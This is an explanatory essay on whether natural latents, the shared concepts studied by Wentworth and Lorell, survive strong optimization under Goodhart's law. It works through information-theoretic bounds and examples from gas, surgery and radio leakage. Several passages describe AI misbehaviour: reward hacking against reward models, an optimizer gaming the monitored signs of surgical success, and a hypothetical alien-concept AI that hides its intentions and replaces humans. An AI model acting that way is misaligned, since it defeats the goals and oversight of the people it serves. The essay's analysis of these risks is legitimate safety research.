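# Do natural latents survive optimization? Concepts that fit typical data and fail at optimized extremes

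## Natural latents and Goodhart's law

A natural latent is a summary of the world that accounts for everything its separate parts have in common, and that an observer can work out from any one part. Temperature is the standard example. The molecules in two distant chunks of gas at equilibrium are related only through the temperature they share, which a thermometer in either chunk can measure. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of agency, have developed the mathematics of such summaries since 2023 to find out when two minds with different internal models must share a concept.

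Goodhart's law comes from economics. Discussing British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Strathern later generalized this into the better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. People who study optimization now apply the law to any search that maximizes a measurable proxy for a goal.

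Natural latents and Goodhart's law are both relevant when a concept serves as a target. Anyone who wants more of something has to pick it out with a concept learned from ordinary cases. Natural latents look well suited to this because they carry over from one mind to another, but it is much less obvious that they carry over from ordinary cases to the peculiar ones a strong optimizer finds.

### Mediation and redundancy

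Someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times, takes a break, and rolls it another 1,000 times. The two batches of rolls, X₁ and X₂, are the observables, the parts of the world that a model makes predictions about. The bias, Λ, is a latent, a variable in the model that nobody observes directly and that helps explain the observables.

To someone who does not know the bias, the first batch is informative about the second: a lot of sixes now makes a lot of sixes later more likely. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing further about the second batch by looking at the first. That is mediation. The observables are independent of one another given the latent:

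P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

Redundancy is the condition that each observable alone determines the latent. Either set of a thousand rolls is enough to estimate the bias well. In the exact version, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) calls a latent that satisfies both conditions a "natural latent".

Either condition is easy to meet without the other. The complete record of the first batch trivially mediates between the batches, because knowing it leaves no uncertainty about X₁. A constant is redundant, because either batch alone determines its value. Meeting both conditions at once is difficult because a mediator must contain all the information that the parts share, while a redundant latent can contain nothing else.

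Many systems have no such variable. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), the post that introduced the idea, gives the example of two flips of one biased coin. The bias mediates between the flips, but a single flip reveals far too little about it. The die example uses two big batches of rolls because the bias would fail redundancy badly across individual rolls. Wentworth and Lorell recommend lumping many small observables together for the same reason.

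The exact case can be pictured as a table, as in *A step in this proof turned out to be invalid* (2025), a post whose main proof later failed. The rows are the possible values of X₁, the columns are the possible values of X₂, and each cell contains the probability of that combination. An exact natural latent exists when the nonzero cells form separate blocks that share no rows or columns, and the observables are independent inside each block. The latent is the label of the block. *Natural Latents: The Math* points out that if no cell in the table is zero, an exact natural latent exists only when the observables are already independent, and the latent is then trivial.

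A latent can still be approximately natural with a little probability outside the blocks, but not with much. For the die, the cells outside the blocks are histories in which, for example, the first batch of rolls looks heavily loaded toward six and the second looks fair. Someone who rolls one die honestly will almost never see this, which is part of why the bias is a natural latent.

### Measuring a near miss

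The die's bias does not meet both conditions exactly. No finite number of rolls determines it exactly, so one has to round. A thousand rolls give the chance of a six to within about one percentage point. Rounding much more finely than that weakens redundancy, because the two batches will often give different last digits. If the rounding is very coarse, the remaining uncertainty within each interval leaves the batches correlated, which weakens mediation. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) therefore claims that the bias is natural "to reasonable precision".

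The exact tally of all the rolls can't replace the bias. The rolls are independent given the bias but not given the tally, because anyone who knows the tally and every roll but one can deduce the missing roll. Wentworth and Lorell think most of the subtle mistakes people make with natural latents come from this sort of problem.

Entropy gives a way to count the misses. The entropy of a variable,

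H(Λ) = −Σ P(λ) log₂ P(λ),

is the average number of bits it takes to specify its value. For a fair coin that is one bit, for a fair die about 2.6. The conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁) is the average number of bits one still needs after seeing X₁. Approximate redundancy is then the requirement that, for every observable,

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε,

and with ε = 0 this is exact redundancy again.

Mediation needs a second tool, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q stands in for a distribution P:

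D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

It is zero when the two are the same, and it grows as Q gives too little probability to things that do happen under P. Approximate mediation compares the actual joint distribution with the one that would hold if mediation were perfect:

D( P[Λ, X] ‖ P[Λ] · ∏ᵢ P[Xᵢ | Λ] ) ≤ ε

With two observables, the left side is the number of bits of information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ. A latent's naturality error is the number of bits by which it violates mediation or redundancy.

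Both formulas are averages weighted by P, so a state that is very rare under P adds very little to either sum, however badly the latent performs there.

The entropy condition is stricter than the one in the 2023 post, which allowed a natural latent to include irrelevant noise (such as the bias of a coin plus one day's rainfall in Honolulu). The stricter definition might exclude useful cases. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had ruled this out, but their proof failed. Lorell's *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) proves that wherever a latent of the looser kind exists over two finite observables, a latent of the stricter kind exists too, with a total error larger by at most a constant factor. Language models produced much of the proof, which was checked in Lean. The constant was 1,771 at first, and other people soon reduced it to 96. With a constant of 96,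 a loose latent with a total error of 0.05 bits guarantees only that some strict latent has an error of at most 4.8 bits, which is close to no guarantee. Numerical experiments suggest that the true constant is about 2, in which case the choice between the definitions hardly matters.

### Why two minds would share a natural latent

Suppose that Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ with error ε_med, and that some other latent Λ′ is redundant over X₁ and X₂ with error ε_red. The first theorem of Wentworth and Lorell is that

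H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Any mediator determines any redundant latent, up to a few bits of error. The usual analogy is that the mediator Λ is the only pipe between X₁ and X₂, so information present at both ends must have gone through it and can be found by looking inside.

The proof is short in the language of entropy, which is how *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* handles it. Write I(A; B | C) for the number of bits that A and B carry about each other when one knows C. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ splits into the part that X₁ would resolve and the part that it would not:

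H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

The last term is at most H(Λ′ | X₁), hence at most ε_red. For the other term, add X₂ to Λ′, which can only increase the information about X₁, and then expand:

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) ≤ ε_med + H(Λ′ | X₂) ≤ ε_med + ε_red

Adding up gives the bound.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with numbers. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails came up more often, and then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually agree on it. Given the second batch, the first median has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left, so by the theorem the bias determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits. (One can halve that.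 The first batch determines its own median with no error at all, so one of the two redundancy terms drops out.)

Nearly all of the 0.058 bits comes from the 6 percent or so of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. For these coins, the median is close to a toss-up and has almost a full bit of uncertainty. For the rest, the uncertainty is close to zero.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. It is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent. If two latents are both natural over the same observables, each determines the other, so they contain the same information.

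The second theorem is about translating between two models of the same environment, Alice's and Bob's. The models give exactly the same probabilities to the observables, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he has, if and only if hers is natural. The guarantee can fail if the models' predictions agree only approximately.

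In one direction, Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, so his determines hers by the first theorem. In the other direction, Bob can choose all of X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, and he can choose X₂ for the same reason. If Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, then it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is what it means to be redundant.

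With the die, Alice might think in terms of the bias while Bob thinks about the die's shape and where the lead sits inside it. Bob's description contains far more detail, but if it accounts for the whole connection between the two batches, he could compute the bias from it to reasonable precision. This result is strong because it assumes little about Bob, but it does assume that he and Alice expect the same rolls.

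### How proxies fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It describes four variants, which Garrabrant first set out in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) with examples from basketball, where the goal is skill and the proxy is height. Regressional Goodhart occurs because an imperfect proxy is partly noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. The tallest candidate will therefore usually be a worse player than his height suggests. In extremal Goodhart, the worlds where the proxy is extremely high differ in kind from the worlds where anyone observed the correlation. In causal Goodhart, the correlation is real, but changing one variable does not change the other, so a person who takes up basketball in order to grow will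 not get taller. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents who find out what the proxy is can game it, as players do when they lie about their height.

Extremal Goodhart is the form of Goodhart's law that matters for natural latents, at least at first. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Height correlates with basketball skill among ordinary tall people, but extrapolating that correlation to Wadlow would have predicted a spectacular player.

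Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways a learned relationship can fail at optimized extremes. In the first, the relationship was too simple. A low-degree polynomial can fit the observed range because the higher-order terms are small there, but selection then moves to a range where they are large. In the second, the relationship was correct where people learned it, but a different one holds elsewhere. Wind speed rises with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, and even careful measurements near the ground would not reveal the second pattern. The second case is worse for a concept, because the person who learned the concept made no mistake.

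Weak optimization may not reveal either. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls extremal Goodhart especially scary because the change often comes "with little or no warning". This is partly because extreme cases are so rare in ordinary data that they can go badly without noticeably weakening the correlation, and partly because a weak optimizer never reaches them.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a toy example in which optimizing a proxy can help at first and fail only at the extreme. A proxy U and a goal V follow a bell-shaped joint distribution with a positive correlation, but only points inside a large disc around the average are feasible. This limit has nothing to do with the correlation. A search draws n points and keeps the one with the largest U. At first, increasing n improves V as well. But V is only average at the point in the disc where U is largest, and with enough draws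 the search ends up there.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the disc has a radius of five standard deviations. The best of a hundred draws then has a V about 2 standard deviations above average, and the best of ten thousand has about 2.7, which is roughly the peak. The best of a billion is back to about 1.7, and further search takes V down toward zero. Someone who checked only at a hundred, a thousand, and ten thousand draws would have seen only improvement.

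*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the same pattern in a much more general setting. However little information about the true goal goes into a proxy, some proxy improves on the status quo as long as the optimizer's capabilities are limited enough. But a sufficiently capable maximizer causes a catastrophe unless the proxy takes an astronomical number of bits to specify. We would expect a good track record at low capability whether or not the proxy leads to catastrophe at high capability, so that record is very little evidence of what will happen at high capability.

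Developers often train language models against a reward model, a learned score that stands in for human judgment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared such a proxy with a "gold" score that represented the true goal. As optimization went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. The paper attributes most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the same explanation for current systems, in which strong optimization moves a model's outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

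### Selection and intervention

An optimizer can reach unusual states in two quite different ways, and much of the disagreement about natural latents depends on which way people have in mind.

The base distribution is the distribution on which someone learned a concept, before any optimization. Selection is optimization that changes only the weights of states the base distribution could already produce. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as a threshold, where a regulator admits only states in which the proxy is at least c. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) similarly conditions on the proxy exceeding m and lets m grow. A gambler who tries out a crate of dice and keeps the one that rolled the most sixes is selecting. If the crate holds n dice, the gambler is at most n times as likely to end up with any given kind of die as when picking one at random. The largest such factor across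 all kinds of dice is the selection ratio.

Intervention is optimization that builds states or mechanisms to which the base distribution gave no probability. For example, the gambler could leave the crate alone and hide a magnet under the table. Manheim and Garrabrant write that a regulator who intervenes "changes the state-space", and this makes causal Goodhart possible, whereas the regressional and extremal variants need only selection. Garrabrant's test for the causal variant is whether the problem disappears when one samples a world with a high proxy value instead of making one. In practice, the boundary between selection and intervention is blurry. A long enough search through possible designs will find objects that nobody would otherwise have come across, and whether that counts as selection depends on what one includes in the base distribution.

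If the gambler switches the magnet on for the first batch and off for the second, the first batch looks loaded and the second looks fair. That is one of the histories outside the blocks, and it now happens every evening. The die no longer has a single bias that anyone could infer from either batch.

Selection can also do damage, although it looks gentler because every die in the crate still has one bias that governs both of its batches. Suppose somebody searches a large stock of Carol's coins and keeps the ones closest to fair. No individual coin changes, but the chosen coins all come from the 6 percent where her two medians tend to disagree. The median's redundancy error was 0.058 bits among ordinary coins, and among the chosen ones it rises toward a full bit as the selection gets stricter.

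Mediation, redundancy and the agreement between Alice and Bob are all conditions on a probability distribution, and their errors are averages over it. An optimizer changes that distribution, whether by selecting or by intervening, so a latent that was natural under the original distribution may not be natural under the new one.

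## The view that naturalness fails where optimization leads

On the most pessimistic view, a strong optimizer tends to reach the very states in which nobody should expect a latent to still be natural. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a latent is natural depends on a probability distribution over states.
2. Approximate naturality is an average over that distribution, so a latent can fail badly in rare states and still count as natural.
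3. A strong optimizer seeks out states that are rare under the base distribution, or builds new ones.
4. Nothing in the two conditions favours their holding in those states.
5. Therefore, a goal that points at the latent loses its guarantee once a strong optimizer pursues it.

### Which premises are true by definition

Naturalness is defined relative to a distribution. Strictly speaking, temperature is natural only over certain chunks of gas, under a certain distribution.

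The premise about averages follows from arithmetic. Suppose a latent has 1,024 possible values and the first observable nearly always determines it exactly, but one time in a million leaves all 1,024 values equally likely. Those cases are each missing 10 bits, which adds only 0.00001 bits to the average error. That is several thousand times less than the error of Carol's median, although selection that made the bad cases a thousand times more common could raise their contribution to 0.01 bits. The theorem about Alice and Bob also bounds an average, so Bob's latent could still be useless for working out Alice's one time in a million. An exactly redundant latent would have no such exceptions, but according to Wentworth and Lorell, the interesting natural latents found in practice are usually approximate.

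Whether strong optimizers end up in rare or new states is an empirical question that depends on what they maximize, how they search, and what they can build.

The fourth premise is true by definition. A state with zero probability adds nothing to either error formula, so a latent could behave in any way there without changing its naturality error. But the latent may still work in such a state for some other reason, such as a law of physics. Whether such a reason exists is an empirical question, and the answer differs from case to case.

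So the conclusion is only that the goal loses its guarantee. The latent may still work perfectly well without one. To expect failure, we also need a reason to think the optimizer will tend to select states in which the parts disagree.

Redundancy sometimes supplies that reason. If any one part is normally enough to determine the latent, people will tend to check only one part. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a bike's colour, which is visible in any small patch of a photograph. An optimizer rewarded for redness in one particular patch could paint the whole bike, but painting only that patch would take much less paint.

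### A gas under two optimizers

The gas from the standard example shows how much depends on the optimizer. Take two separate cubic millimetres of helium in a sealed container at room temperature and normal pressure. Each holds about N = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms. Anyone who measures the total energy of the atoms in one chunk can estimate the temperature with a relative error of about

√(2 / 3N),

which here is five parts in a billion, or less than two millionths of a kelvin. The two chunks therefore give the same temperature at any reasonable level of rounding, which is redundancy. Given the temperature, the detailed motion of the atoms in one chunk reveals practically nothing about the motion in the other, because collisions scramble it. That is mediation.

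The first optimizer's goal is a hotter gas, and it uses a heater that warms the whole container from 300 K to 3,000 K. If nobody ever saw this container above 310 K, the base distribution may have given this state zero probability, so the heater is intervening. Once the gas has settled, the latent has a new value, but both conditions still hold. The relative error doesn't depend on temperature, so each chunk is as good a thermometer as before, and collisions still scramble everything else.

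This reaches a limit at tens of thousands of kelvin, where helium atoms lose their electrons and the gas becomes a plasma. The electrons and ions in a plasma can have different temperatures. Wentworth and Lorell define a phase change as a point where different variables become natural, rather than one where the old variables just take new values. A plasma with two temperatures would fit that definition.

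The second optimizer aims to make the left half of the container hot, regardless of what happens to the right half. It sorts the atoms, letting fast ones through to the left and slow ones through to the right, until the left half is at 350 K and the right half is at 250 K. This sorter is Maxwell's demon, but an ordinary refrigerator gets much the same result by pumping heat from one place to another. A thermometer in the left half no longer gives the temperature of the right half.

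If everyone knows that the sorter always produces a gap of 100 K, anyone can still work out one half's temperature from the other's. The average temperature is then still a natural latent, with a new rule for reading it. The problem arises when the gap varies.

Suppose the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 K, and the average temperature could also be anything over a wide range. No single temperature then satisfies both redundancy and mediation. A reading from the left half leaves the average uncertain over a 50 K range, which is about 5.6 bits of redundancy error when temperatures are rounded to the nearest kelvin. The average also no longer mediates, because someone who knows it can use the left half's temperature to calculate the right half's. Listing both temperatures would restore mediation, but neither half alone reveals both.

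Nobody would find the sorted state by searching through ordinary samples of gas. The chance that two such chunks at equilibrium differ in temperature by even 1 percent is roughly one in 10 to the power of 400 billion, but a refrigerator produces a bigger difference within minutes. So for the gas, selection is harmless in practice, but intervention is dangerous.

The heated gas and the sorted gas are both in new states, but the latent, temperature, fails only in the sorted gas. Temperature is common to the whole gas because heat flows from hotter parts to colder ones. The heater leaves that process running, while the sorter works against it. So the novelty of a state is a poor guide to whether a latent will fail there. A better guide is what made the parts agree, and whether interfering with it would help the optimizer reach its objective.

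Wentworth and Lorell give a more general example that raises the same question. In some systems, one feature of the state almost certainly stays the same over a certain period while everything else gets scrambled. That feature is a natural latent between the state at the start and the state at the end. The amount of gas in a sealed container is such a feature until somebody opens the valve. An optimizer with the goal of reducing the amount of gas will look for the valve, even if people rarely opened it before.

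### Laser surgery and acid

Cancer surgery is a messier case, and people care about the outcome. In *If I were a well-intentioned AI*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) imagines a well-intentioned system that doesn't know much. It has seen surgeons cut out tumours, and after each operation it received a score roughly reflecting how many cancerous cells remained. Now it must treat patients itself, and it can use a scalpel, use a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid.

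Imitating the surgeons' use of a scalpel is safe, but the system can't do much better than the surgeons by doing so. The laser and the acid both remove tumours more effectively, and the acid leaves no cancerous cells at all. Neither method appears in the training examples, and the score doesn't penalize the acid.

Armstrong suggests looking at what else went along with a high score. Successful patients lived for some years after the operation and thanked the surgeon. Because they lived longer, they also paid more taxes and were more prone to dementia. They complained more about pain, because patients whose operations had failed had other complaints. Armstrong calls this pattern a "web of connotations". Laser patients would still fit it, but dissolved patients would not.

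Armstrong was writing before anyone had defined natural latents, but the example is easy to restate in those terms. The success of the treatment is the latent, and the cell count, the patient's survival and the patient's gratitude are observables. In ordinary cases each observable is some evidence of success, though this redundancy is very rough, since some grateful patients relapse. After the acid, the observables conflict, because the cell count indicates a perfect result but the patient's death indicates a disaster. The acid is therefore like the sorter, while the laser is like the heater because the method is new but the observables still agree.

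This suggests a safeguard: monitor several observables that normally go together, and stop when they no longer do. For instance, being free of pain ordinarily goes along with having a good life, so Armstrong wants the system to keep reducing pain but stop before the patient is blissfully drugged at every moment, when the two no longer go together.

Armstrong acknowledges that the safeguard has drawbacks. A system that preserved the whole pattern would make sure to cause some excess pain, would not let the risk of dementia fall, and would prod patients to thank it and fill out their tax returns. The prodding is the worst of these for natural latents, because thanks that the system has solicited are no longer evidence that the treatment worked. If an optimizer can produce each sign separately, it can keep them all in agreement after they have stopped indicating anything, and checking for disagreement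 won't help.

### Wentworth's reconstruction of Yudkowsky

Wentworth has described a related form of pessimism that he does not share. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he looks for a single belief that would turn his picture of AI into that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that very different minds will use the same concepts for the same environment. Yudkowsky has written that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

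Wentworth then considers what would follow if somebody built a system far more capable than people, with internal concepts so foreign that human concepts could not be faithfully translated into them. The translation might, for example, be too long to fit in the system. Such a system could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words mean. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would go by its own notion of "human", and it might replace people with something that fitted that notion equally well and took fewer resources. It would also know that its goals and ours would diverge outside familiar conditions, which would give it a reason to hide its intentions.

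In this story, people die as soon as such a system optimizes hard enough for the translation to fail. Wentworth calls the story oversimplified. In the more careful version, a faithful translation does exist but is very long, so giving the system a human concept correctly would require extremely high precision.

All of this is Wentworth's account, not Yudkowsky's. Wentworth says he is using his own frames and is not attempting an Intellectual Turing Test, which would mean stating the position well enough to pass for someone who holds it. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find something like our concept of an electron in an AI, and that he worries more about concepts that depend on a mind's own internals.

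Wentworth gives about a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this. That estimate doesn't apply to the five-step argument, which starts from a different assumption. In Wentworth's reconstruction, the human and machine concepts never really matched, and ordinary use wasn't extreme enough to expose the difference. In the five-step argument, the concepts may match very well until an optimizer changes the states they describe, so someone could be sure that an AI has our concept of temperature and still worry about the sorter.

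Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that neural networks contain a great deal of interpretable structure, and that different networks largely converge on common internal representations. This evidence is a reason to doubt that machine concepts are wholly alien. It is much weaker evidence against the five-step argument, which is consistent with concepts converging on ordinary data.

### Whether a long search leads somewhere strange

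The premise that strong optimizers reach rare or new states is the easiest to dispute on factual grounds. In *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, David Manheim (2019) objects to one common argument for it, that a long search must eventually find something extreme. He argues that search time alone does not show this.

The idea that more optimization gives a more extreme result comes from picturing optimization as drawing random points and keeping the best one, where it is true. Most real optimization works differently. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, starts at some point and repeatedly steps in a direction that improves the score. It can quickly reach a point that random draws would almost never hit, or run for a long time without reaching an extreme one because the problem is hard or the method is inefficient.

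Manheim suggests watching for other signs, such as an extreme input or a proxy value that is extreme compared with most of the space, particularly at the top of a very tall and narrow peak. In his example, engineers keep cutting a rocket's weight to save money. The rocket does well in real tests but later fails in an untested scenario because the cuts left a structural weakness. The rocket's low weight was the warning sign, and the engineers would have learned very little from the number of designs they tried.

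John Maxwell replied in the comments with the example of early stopping, the practice of halting a neural network's training before it fits its training data as closely as it can. He suggested that this may help because an optimizer that runs long enough is liable to end up on one of those tall, narrow peaks, where performance carries over poorly to new cases. Abram Demski agreed that this was a good point. Manheim is right that a long search doesn't prove that a result is extreme, but if Maxwell is also right, searching longer with a given method on a given problem makes an extreme result more likely. The premise only has to describe a tendency, so this is enough to support it.

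Demski added that arguments this abstract are mainly good for raising concerns. He thinks that when the possible loss is enormous, people should pay attention to vague concerns but not trust vague reassurances. Maxwell answered that some concerns are too vague to be useful, and that the value lies in making them concrete.

Measuring optimization by its results would avoid the dispute about search time, but the argument would then depend entirely on the fourth premise. Yudkowsky proposed something like this in 2008, when he equated optimization power with the ability to hit states that rank high in a preference ordering. If "strong" means reaching a state that very few others match, then strong optimizers reach rare states by definition, and the third premise is safe. But the helium at 3,000 K is also a rare state in this sense, and temperature is still natural there.

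*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance how much optimization is too much, and proposes limiting optimization in general-purpose AI systems partly for that reason. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* points out that claims about dangerous amounts of optimization are often ambiguous. They may mean that every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimization, which may differ between goals, or that a single amount is dangerous for all of them.

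The same ambiguity affects natural latents. Each latent might fail at its own level of optimization, possibly far beyond anything anyone will build, or one level might break them all. The gas example suggests that even a single latent need not always fail at the same level. A heater can warm the helium by 2,700 K without making temperature any less natural, but if a sorter creates an unpredictable temperature difference of a few kelvin, temperature to the nearest degree is no longer a natural latent.

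## The view that the right concept holds under any pressure

Wentworth thinks that some concepts survive heavy optimization and that people can find them. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), he accepts that crude proxies fail. In one well-known story, planners rewarded a Soviet factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones, then rewarded it for total weight and got heavy lumps of steel. But he rejects the common view that every proxy must fail eventually. He uses the term "True Name" for a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended under a lot of optimization, and his main example involves a device that leaks radio signals.

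### Zero correlation and zero mutual information

Engineers designing secure electronics might want to stop an adversary from learning about the internal signals by listening to stray radio emissions. They design the device so that the emissions have zero correlation with those signals. But zero correlation is an imperfect proxy for zero leakage, and an adversary later extracts information using fourth-order statistics (averages of products of four measurements).

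It takes very little to build such a case. Let the internal signal S be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The leaked signal R always has the same size as S, but a fair coin decides its sign. The joint probabilities are:

| | S = −2 | S = −1 | S = 1 | S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = −2 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| R = −1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| R = 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| R = 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |

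Both signals average zero, and so does their product, because the positive and negative cases cancel. The correlation is therefore zero. But R² always equals S², which shows up in the fourth-order averages:

E[S²R²] = 8.5, while E[S²] · E[R²] = 6.25.

If the signals were independent, the two numbers would be equal. An adversary who squares R learns the size of S, though not its sign, and can guess S correctly half the time instead of a quarter.

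Mutual information, the number of bits that two variables carry about each other, does detect this leak:

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

(The table also happens to split into two blocks with independence inside each, so the size of the signal is an exact natural latent of S and R. The one leaked bit is that latent.)

Mutual information is zero only when every cell equals its row total times its column total, which here would mean 1/16 everywhere. S would then have the same distribution whatever value R took. No analysis of R could help the adversary, since for any function g,

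I(S; g(R)) ≤ I(S; R) = 0.

Wentworth counts zero mutual information as a True Name because it means an adversary can't learn anything about the hidden information from the signal, however they process it. Zero correlation only stops an adversary who looks for linear relationships.

People sometimes find such formulations by accident. Wentworth points out that markets and reputation gave producers a reason to make good nails long before anyone had robust mathematics to describe them. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, because it is hard to tell which parts of a design matter without the mathematics.

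The one-time pad's security depends on the sender never reusing a key. Someone who intercepts two messages under the same key can combine them so that the key cancels out. The security proof is still correct, but it assumes a different joint distribution. Likewise, the inequality in the radio example covers unlimited analysis of R under a fixed distribution, but an adversary who can tamper with the device may change that distribution.

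Even without tampering, the guarantee covers only the signals that the engineers included. Suppose the key is one random bit, the radio leaks an independent random bit, and the device draws extra power exactly when the two bits differ. Each signal alone has zero mutual information with the key, but anyone who records both can work out the key.

So the example refutes the claim that every proxy fails under every kind of pressure. It supports natural latents less strongly, because an optimizer can undermine a natural latent by changing the distribution.

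### Approximate guarantees

A commenter called TLW objected to *Why Agent Foundations?* because nobody can confirm in practice that a real device has zero mutual information with its emissions. Two independent fair coins, each flipped three times, may both come up heads, heads, tails, and that sample has 0.92 bits of mutual information. TLW also thought an exact zero was physically impossible, because any influences between the two signals would have to cancel perfectly.

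Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. Suppose a proxy p is within ε of the true goal u in every state. Let x_p be the state that maximizes the proxy and x_u the state that maximizes the goal. Then

u(x_p) ≥ p(x_p) − ε ≥ p(x_u) − ε ≥ u(x_u) − 2ε.

If a proxy is within ε of the true objective everywhere, maximizing it gives a result at most 2ε worse than the true optimum, however powerful the optimizer is. Real Goodhart failures involve a proxy that approximates the objective well in one region and badly elsewhere.

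Wentworth's reply is correct, but it depends on the proxy being close in every state, and naturality errors are only averages. Mutual information is also an average. A device that broadcasts its whole 128-bit key once in a million uses, and is otherwise silent, leaks only about 0.0001 bits per use on average, but an adversary who could trigger the broadcast would get the entire key. Applying Wentworth's reply to natural latents would require a bound on the error in each state the optimizer can reach, which approximate mediation and redundancy don't provide.

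Another commenter suggested that engineers could put a thick enough lead wall around the device to bring the leak within a tolerable range, as long as no intelligent and resourceful adversary was working against it. The commenter admitted that nobody yet knows how to achieve such tolerances against the optimization a superhuman AI could apply.

A commenter in the thread gave the most useful defence of True Names, which is a more modest one. Secure electronics can fail because the designers overlooked a channel, such as the vibrations the circuits make, or because they knew about a channel but not about some clever way to exploit it. A True Name deals with the clever exploits, and can also guide the search for overlooked channels because a proof makes its assumptions explicit. The commenter thought the strategy was "kind of sunk" if the aim was a method that could withstand unlimited optimization.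 Wentworth called the account basically right, and added that a proof with stated assumptions can rule out large classes of unknown problems at once.

### Reasons to expect a natural latent to be robust

Scott Garrabrant mostly agreed with the post but doubted that robustness to pressure is what makes something a True Name, and thought it was a consequence of being one. Inertia, for example, makes an object hard to push, but "hard to push" is not a good account of what inertia is. Wentworth agreed, though he thought robustness might still be a sufficient condition. If they are right, calling natural latents robust explains nothing, and the case for them has to rest on whatever would make them robust.

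Recurrence is one possible sign that a formulation is right. Wentworth argues that True Names should in a sense be the easiest things to find, because they "show up all over the place". Someone who studies many instances of a concept should be able to extract the same formulation from any of them. He does not treat recurrence as proof. His "acid test" is to establish, by both mathematics and experiment, that whatever satisfies the formulation also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

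Natural latents may also reflect the world more than any particular learner. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an AI safety podcast interview, Wentworth uses the example of a baby learning the word "apple". There are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort million-bit images into apples and non-apples. Learning the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples, but a baby needs one or two. The baby must already have a short list of things that words are likely to mean, and people must have similar lists, since they can talk to each other.

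Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, accepts much of this but thinks the patterns come from the world and the learner together. In his comment on *Alignment By Default*, he says that brains, and to a lesser extent image-recognition networks, have biases towards patterns that recur, that are compact in space and time, and that consist of smaller patterns close together. Neither is therefore likely to form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part". Byrnes expects future systems to have the same biases, so he expects a lot of overlap in concepts. But if the overlap depends partly on shared biases, agreement between learners is weaker evidence about the world, since they might all make the same mistake in an unfamiliar state.

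The best reason to expect robustness is that a system's dynamics conserve some latents. On AXRP, Wentworth described what he calls the telephone theorem, which applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours. A message that passes through many neighbours loses whatever noise can wipe out, so the only information that matters far away is information that survives each step almost perfectly. Wentworth adds that anything trying to influence distant things can do so only through this information.

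Information can also survive over time, as the amount of gas in a sealed container does. Wentworth and Lorell describe this case using a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states, with odds that depend only on its current state. The chain must have two separate timescales, so that one component barely changes while the rest mixes.

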